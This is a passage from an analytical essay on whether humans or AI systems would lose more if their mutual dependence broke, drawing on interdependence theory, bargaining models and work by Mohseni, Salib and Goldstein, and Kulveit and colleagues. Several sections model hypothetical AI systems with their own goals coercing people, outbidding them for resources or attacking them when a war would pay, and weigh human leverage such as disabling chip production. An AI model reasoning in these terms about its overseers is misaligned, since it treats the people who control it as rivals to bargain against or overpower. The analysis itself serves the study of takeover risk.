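This is still well below AI's mean loss of 4.6 percent without upkeep, and the chance of collapse would have to exceed about 6 percent before society's mean loss was larger. Yet society now faces a possible loss twice as large as the worst hardware figure. A guaranteed loss of 1.5 percent would be a mild recession, and most people would surely prefer it to a 1 percent chance of collapse.

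There is no good estimate of that chance. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) discusses the danger in general terms. If people had to restrict critical infrastructure to contain an AI system, the damage would grow the longer the restrictions lasted and could become catastrophic. The 1 percent and 60 percent above are invented, and an estimate should show how the result changes with other values instead of reporting only an average across them.

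The closest published calculation concerns companies that a court forces to stop using a piece of software. Eslamimehr (2026), in *Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises*, simulated the loss 200,000 times for each possible response at a bank, a mobile operator and an airline, using synthetic data based on public benchmarks. The mean losses were nearly equal for the bank ($464 million) and the mobile operator ($447 million), but in the worst 1 percent of simulations the bank lost at least $1,226 million and the operator at least $806 million.

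Eslamimehr also ran the usual shortcut of putting one typical value into each input. The resulting estimates were too low, and the bank's simulated loss exceeded the shortcut's estimate in nearly two-thirds of the simulations. One reason is that backlogs grow faster than outages. If customers' total waiting time rises with the square of an outage's length, outages of 2 and 10 hours produce 4 and 100 units of waiting, an average of 52. A single 6-hour outage, the average length, produces only 36. For the airline, waiting for the order to end ranked best under the shortcut but worst in the full simulation.

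The input that mattered most was how customers reacted at the bank and how long the order lasted at the airline. A comparison between society and AI should also identify its most important input. The simplest way is to set each input to a low and then a high value, keeping the others at their central values, and note which changes affect which loss is larger.

In the deep-dependence case where both services and upkeep stop, society loses between 9 and 40 percent of the year's output if its starting loss is between 15 and 45 percent and the time constant is between 52 and 208 weeks. AI loses between 2 and 29 percent of its capacity. If AI's loss stays at 4.6 percent, society loses more across the full range of its inputs. But raising the capacity each hardware fault removes to its highest value is enough by itself to make AI lose more, so that input decides which loss is larger.

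With shallow dependence, changing one input at a time could make the ranking of the two losses look more robust than it is. Lengthening society's time constant from 12 weeks to 52 raises its loss to 2.5 percent, and using the lowest hardware figure cuts AI's loss to 1.6 percent. Neither change alone reverses the ranking, but the two together do, so the important inputs should also be varied in pairs.

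An operator could narrow the hardware range fairly cheaply by leaving one hall of machines unrepaired for a few months and recording how much work it could still do. Narrowing the range for society's time constant would take much longer, because that constant depends on how quickly people can relearn work they have stopped doing.

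## Whether the side that loses less has more power

In the worked example, AI lost far more than even the deeply dependent society when its electricity was cut. This suggests that people could get almost anything they asked for by threatening to switch the machines off. But the same society lost more than AI when only services and upkeep stopped, so whoever controlled the services could also make a threat. A comparison of losses is relevant to power only if it uses a cut that the threatening side could actually make. Even then, showing that the side that loses less would get its way requires a further argument.

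### The case for a cheaper exit

Keohane and Nye, in *Interdependence in World Politics*, describe power as the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't, at an acceptable loss to oneself. The side that depends less on a relationship can start or threaten a change that would hurt it less than its partner. Its threat to leave is believable because leaving would do it little harm, and the partner will accept worse terms if a break would be worse still. In a passage that Baldwin quotes, Hirschman likewise traced a country's influence over a trading partner to the partner's gain from the trade. Liu and Yang, economists who build on Hirschman, ask whether trade lets countries coerce one another in peacetime.

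Vulnerability, the loss that remains after adapting, matters more here than sensitivity, because a partner that can adapt with little loss need not give in to threats. An oil company may appear to have more power than a host government because their agreement lets it set output and prices. But the company loses that advantage if the government can cancel the agreement without losing much.

Keohane and Nye treat being the less dependent side as only a potential source of power. The more dependent side may be more willing to suffer, as the United States found when it tried to coerce North Vietnam. One reply is that a loss should count for less if the side that bears it minds it less, which would make willingness to suffer part of the measure. That works only if someone can estimate this willingness beforehand. If the only evidence of it is who gave way, the measure will fit any outcome and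 so can't predict one. A threat can also fail even when carrying it out does little harm to the side that made it. The Pentagon dropped Claude but didn't get the unrestricted use it had demanded.

A side can also be too divided to use its advantage. Canada often did well in disputes with the United States partly because the smaller country could be more united. In the grain trade of the 1970s, Washington could use its stronger position only while the interest groups that profited from exports did not control policy. A government can sometimes overrule such groups, but doing so hurts it politically, and the loss curve does not include that harm.

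Force can outrank both kinds of economic advantage. When the United States exploited Japan's vulnerability to an embargo in 1940 and 1941, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and the Philippines. But Keohane and Nye add that a country usually loses more by using force than by using economic pressure, so force isn't always the better tool for a given purpose. Governments can compel companies at home with smaller losses. The US government, for example, issued an order about access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 rather than bargain with Anthropic.

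### Terms that already reflect dependence

Wagner (1988) raised a deeper objection in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*. He used bargaining theory to argue that unequal dependence doesn't by itself give the less dependent side political influence.

Suppose a bank and an AI company together create 100 units of value a year. If their talks fail, the bank can still make 40 with its fallback, and the company can make 10 by renting out its machines. An agreement therefore creates 50 more than the two could make apart. Each side gets

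share = own fallback + w × (total value − both fallbacks)

The weight w is the other side's impatience divided by the sum of both sides' impatience, where impatience is the rate at which a side discounts a delayed deal. Two equally patient sides each get 25 of the extra 50.

| Bank's fallback | Company's fallback | Impatience | Bank gets | Company gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | Equal | 65 | 35 |
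| 20 | 10 | Equal | 55 | 45 |
| 40 | 10 | Bank three times as impatient | 52.5 | 47.5 |

The bank loses 10 units a year if it lets its fallback shrink from 40 to 20, even if the company never threatens anything. It loses slightly more if it keeps the fallback but can't wait. Wagner notes that the less needy side may be the more impatient one. If both sides expect to settle eventually, the relevant fallback is what each gets while talks are stalled. The early part of a loss curve may therefore matter more in a short dispute than the level each side would reach after adapting.

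In the first row, the bank and the company would each lose 25 in a breakdown, which is 38 percent of the bank's income and 71 percent of the company's. This difference doesn't mean the bank could demand more, even though it makes the company look nearly twice as dependent. The bank already gets 65 because it has the better fallback, and to demand more it would have to risk losing as much as the company.

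Now suppose the bank also wants the company to stop serving a certain customer. This is worth 10 to the bank and would cost the company 6. They can agree on a payment of 8, which leaves each better off by 2. If stopping would cost the company 15, no payment works for both, so the company refuses. Neither outcome changes if the bank's fallback falls to 20. Wagner's central point is that one side can buy a political concession with economic benefits only if the exchange leaves both better off than bargaining over the economic gains alone, and the degree of dependence doesn't determine whether it will. A large country that already sets its tariffs to get the best possible terms of trade has no unused advantage to exchange for influence.

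Wagner's argument assumes that both sides know each other's position and that the terms keep up with it. A contract signed five years ago may be out of date. If the bank has since let its experienced staff go, the company can demand more at the next renewal, and this unexploited advantage is what people usually mean by leverage. AI use is changing so fast that many contracts are probably out of date like this. Even where Wagner's result holds, dependence still has its ordinary cost, since the bank in the second row pays for its weaker position every year.

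Trade agreements show the same pattern. *Bargaining power in a globalized world* proposes that a strong economy wins fewer concessions when its companies rely on inputs from the other country. In agreements on services, larger economies conceded less, but dependence on the partner's inputs offset part of that advantage. This is good evidence that dependence affects the terms of a deal, but it doesn't show that the less dependent side can get concessions on unrelated matters.

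### Who would make the threat

Society can't threaten to switch AI off unless someone can act for it. Suppose ten rival firms could each keep enough trained staff to work without AI, at a cost of 5 a year, and each firm that did so would weaken the AI companies' bargaining position enough to save all ten firms 1 a year each. If all ten keep their staff, each saves 10 and pays 5, for a net gain of 5. But a firm that dismissed its staff while the other nine kept theirs would save 9 and pay nothing. A firm that was the only one to keep its staff would lose 4, so without an agreement, none of them does.

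Switching off AI is even harder because a firm that does it alone also loses customers to rivals. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to face a similar disadvantage, possibly until they can no longer compete. A state that gives up AI while its rivals keep it has the same problem. The national loss from a general disconnection is therefore a poor guide to what one firm or state would risk by disconnecting first.

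A rule that applies to everyone can solve this within one jurisdiction. The EU, for instance, requires banks to maintain exit plans, which puts similar costs on all of them. States have no common authority, so they would need an agreement that lets each check whether the others comply.

Leverage may also belong to only a few people. Mohseni proves that if an AI can buy an input from any of several identical groups, the groups undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal, however much the AI needs the input. A small group that controlled chips and data centres could keep its leverage until AI was nearly independent, while everyone else lost theirs much earlier. Whether everyone else benefited would then depend on how that group treated them.

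The AI side may have no party that can bargain. A threat requires someone who can make a demand, carry out the threat if the other side refuses, and stop if it agrees. A chatbot that goes down for three hours does none of this, however much its users lose. Operators can do all three, so they can use their customers' dependence by raising prices, restricting what customers do, or withdrawing a model.

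An operator's threat to disconnect is most believable against a single customer, because the operator would lose only that customer's payments. However, the customer may be able to move to a rival. Disconnecting a whole country would do more damage, but the operator would lose a large income and risk the government taking control by law.

If AI systems had goals of their own and could act on them, the AI side might also be divided. Mohseni shows that competing AIs would bid up the share people receive, but only up to the full value of what people contribute. Copies of one model, or systems from one developer, might not compete this way.

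### What happens when AI stops needing people

In the model by Mohseni, the test of mutual need is whether people end up better off than they were before AI. There is one unit of resources to divide, and people receive a share x. Human wellbeing is

1 − e^(−s × x)

where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people have everything and s is 1. If AI raises s to 5, people need only a fifth of the resources to be as well off as before. This required share is 1/s.

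The AI turns each unit of resources it keeps into an amount κ (kappa) of whatever it wants, as long as people receive the minimum share that sustains their work. If they receive less, the AI keeps only the fraction θ of its productivity, as described earlier. The first theorem assumes an AI that doesn't care about people at all, and its main part follows in a few steps:

1. With all the resources and no human help, the AI produces κ × θ.
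2. If it leaves people a sufficient share x, it produces κ × (1 − x).
3. It therefore gains from the arrangement only if x is below 1 − θ.
4. People are better off than before AI only if x is above 1/s.
5. Both can gain only if 1/s, and also the minimum share that sustains human work, are below 1 − θ.

Capability, κ, cancels out, so a far more capable AI can still have reason to pay people well if it needs them as much as before. But when θ reaches 1, people add nothing to its output, so it has no reason to pay them.

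The theorem's second part adds the damage people could do if bargaining failed. Mohseni writes this as γ (gamma), a fraction of what the AI could produce with everything working. The AI will now accept any share below 1 − θ + γ. The table assumes that s is 5 and that human work needs a share of 10 percent.

| AI's independence, θ | Damage people could do, γ | Most the AI would give up | Can people keep the 20% they need? |
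|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10% | No |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | No |
| 1 | 0.3 | 30% | Yes |
| 1 | 0.03 | 3% | No |

In the fourth row, the AI pays only because it would lose more in a conflict, so it would be better off without people. In the last row, people threaten the same damage, but the AI has become ten times as productive, so the damage is a tenth as large relative to what the AI can produce.

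When an AI depends on people completely, they have something to bargain with, but they still might not end up better off. Bargaining protects each side only against doing worse than it would if talks failed, and failed talks could leave people worse off than they were before AI. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give people just enough to keep them working. With the table's numbers, a 10 percent share gives people about 62 percent of their earlier wellbeing, and they'd accept it if failed talks left them with less.

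The algebra is simple, and the conclusion depends mostly on assumptions about the future. Mohseni assumes that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable, and that people's ability to damage it doesn't keep pace. New tasks that only people can do might keep θ below 1 indefinitely. The required share could also shrink. If AI made the resources people hold 100 times as productive, people would need only 1 percent, and exchange could work until θ reached 0.99, provided that human work also needed less than 1 percent.

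Once AI is fully independent and people can't damage it, only an AI that cares about people would leave them enough. Mohseni measures this care as a weight α (alpha) between 0 and 1 on human wellbeing and shows that α must be at least

κ × x ÷ (κ × x + 0.63)

where x is now the share people need. If people need 20 percent, the minimum is 0.24 when κ is 1 and 0.97 when κ is 100. The exact figures depend on the units, but the rise toward 1 does not. It does depend on AI's use for extra resources growing faster than people's. If resources in human hands also became 100 times as productive, the minimum would stay at 0.24. Mohseni calls this the premise of insatiable goals and accepts that it may be false.

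An independent AI might also leave people alone. Mohseni agrees that people would then keep what they had before. But an AI could make them poorer without violence by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

An AI whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it no longer needs to. People who expect worse terms later may halt its development now, even when both sides would gain from continuing if the AI kept its promise. Mohseni therefore recommends building ways to enforce such promises while people can still halt the transition.

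### Legal rights and repeated trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law could make cooperation last much longer. They start from a game in which people and a capable AI with different goals can each attack or ignore the other. Each cell lists the AI's payoff first and the humans' second.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
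| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would prefer peace. Salib and Goldstein think present law pushes the two sides into this situation, because an owner may switch off or retrain an AI at will. A treaty not to attack wouldn't help, since the winner of a war could destroy the courts meant to enforce it.

They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then sell people a vaccine design in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. Each trade is worth only 3 to each side, but the two sides can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could get from a successful surprise attack.

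This calculation ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say discounting would only increase the number of trades required, but that is true only for low discount rates. An endless series of payments of 3 is worth more than 5,000 today only if the discount rate is below 0.06 percent per trade. With one trade a day, that limit is about 24 percent a year, so cooperation is easily the better choice, but with one trade a week it is about 3 percent a year, and a moderately impatient AI would attack. Larger trades would favor cooperation but wouldn't guarantee it. Even when trade is worth more, mutual attack remains a possible outcome, because a side that expects an attack does best to attack as well. Salib and Goldstein see legal rights partly as a signal that people intend to cooperate.

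The proposal also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, which they illustrate with a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300. An AI might likewise hire people to maintain servers because its own computing time is too valuable to spend on the job.

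Comparative advantage gives an AI a reason to hire people only if they don't use up whatever the AI is short of. If chips are scarce, hiring people saves chips. If energy is scarce, feeding and housing a worker may take more energy than running a robot, and Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then gain by taking the energy for itself. Mohseni adds that comparative advantage shows only that people contribute something. To stay as well off as before AI, they must contribute more than the share of resources they need.

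War destroys resources, which gives each side another reason to trade. If a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40 percent from fighting and would accept any deal that gave it more. If an AI had a 95 percent chance of winning a war that destroyed only 2 percent, it would expect 93 percent from fighting, so a deal would leave people at most 7 percent. Salib and Goldstein agree that rights would not restrain an AI that could win with almost no losses and had nothing to gain from trade. They suggest forbidding AIs to improve themselves without human oversight, and building systems that could cripple advanced chip production in an emergency. Such systems would raise Mohseni's γ, so the two accounts disagree more about how long people can keep some leverage than about the logic.

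Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence, including a survey of research in which studies linking trade with peace outnumbered those finding the opposite by about two to one. *Economic Interdependence*, one of the exceptions, covers pairs of countries between 1870 and 1938 and finds that extensive economic ties made military disputes more likely and had no effect on wars. The finding about wars is weak because the data included only 14 of them, but the finding about disputes is a good reason not to assume that dependence makes either side peaceful.

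### Influence lost without a threat

All these arguments are about two sides that could break off relations. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence without any AI seeking power or making a demand. Economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need human work, and partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Labour has received about 60 percent of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP. If AI did most of the work, workers would receive less income, and firms would have less reason to produce what workers want.

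The same could happen to governments. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits needs its citizens' work less, so it has less reason to listen to them. Firms that gain from automation can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion in its favour. People speed this up when they stop training for work they expect AI to do soon, because society would then take longer to recover from losing its AI systems, before anyone has tried to exploit that weakness.

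Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include only feedback that makes the problem worse. People who see their position weakening may organise, and the resulting conflict could slow or reverse the process. Their beliefs matter as much as the technology, just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could disrupt society before the AI arrives.

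The objection is convincing against any claim that gradual disempowerment is inevitable. It is weaker against the claim that it could happen, because Jedlička describes ways resistance might arise but doesn't estimate whether it would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues also anticipate resistance, but argue that pressure in one area undermines resistance in the others. Their argument implies that strikes would lose much of their force, since an employer whose AI does the work can ignore a walkout. Votes and laws depend less directly on labour, so the dispute is largely about whether governments would still answer to people they no longer needed.

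Sienicki and Sienicki offer a useful test for the stages in between. Handing work to AI isn't permanent disempowerment as long as people keep the right to decide, the means to replace the systems, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A ministry that has handed most of its casework to AI may still have all three. But if it no longer has anyone who can do the work, it has lost the means to use its legal right to switch the systems off.
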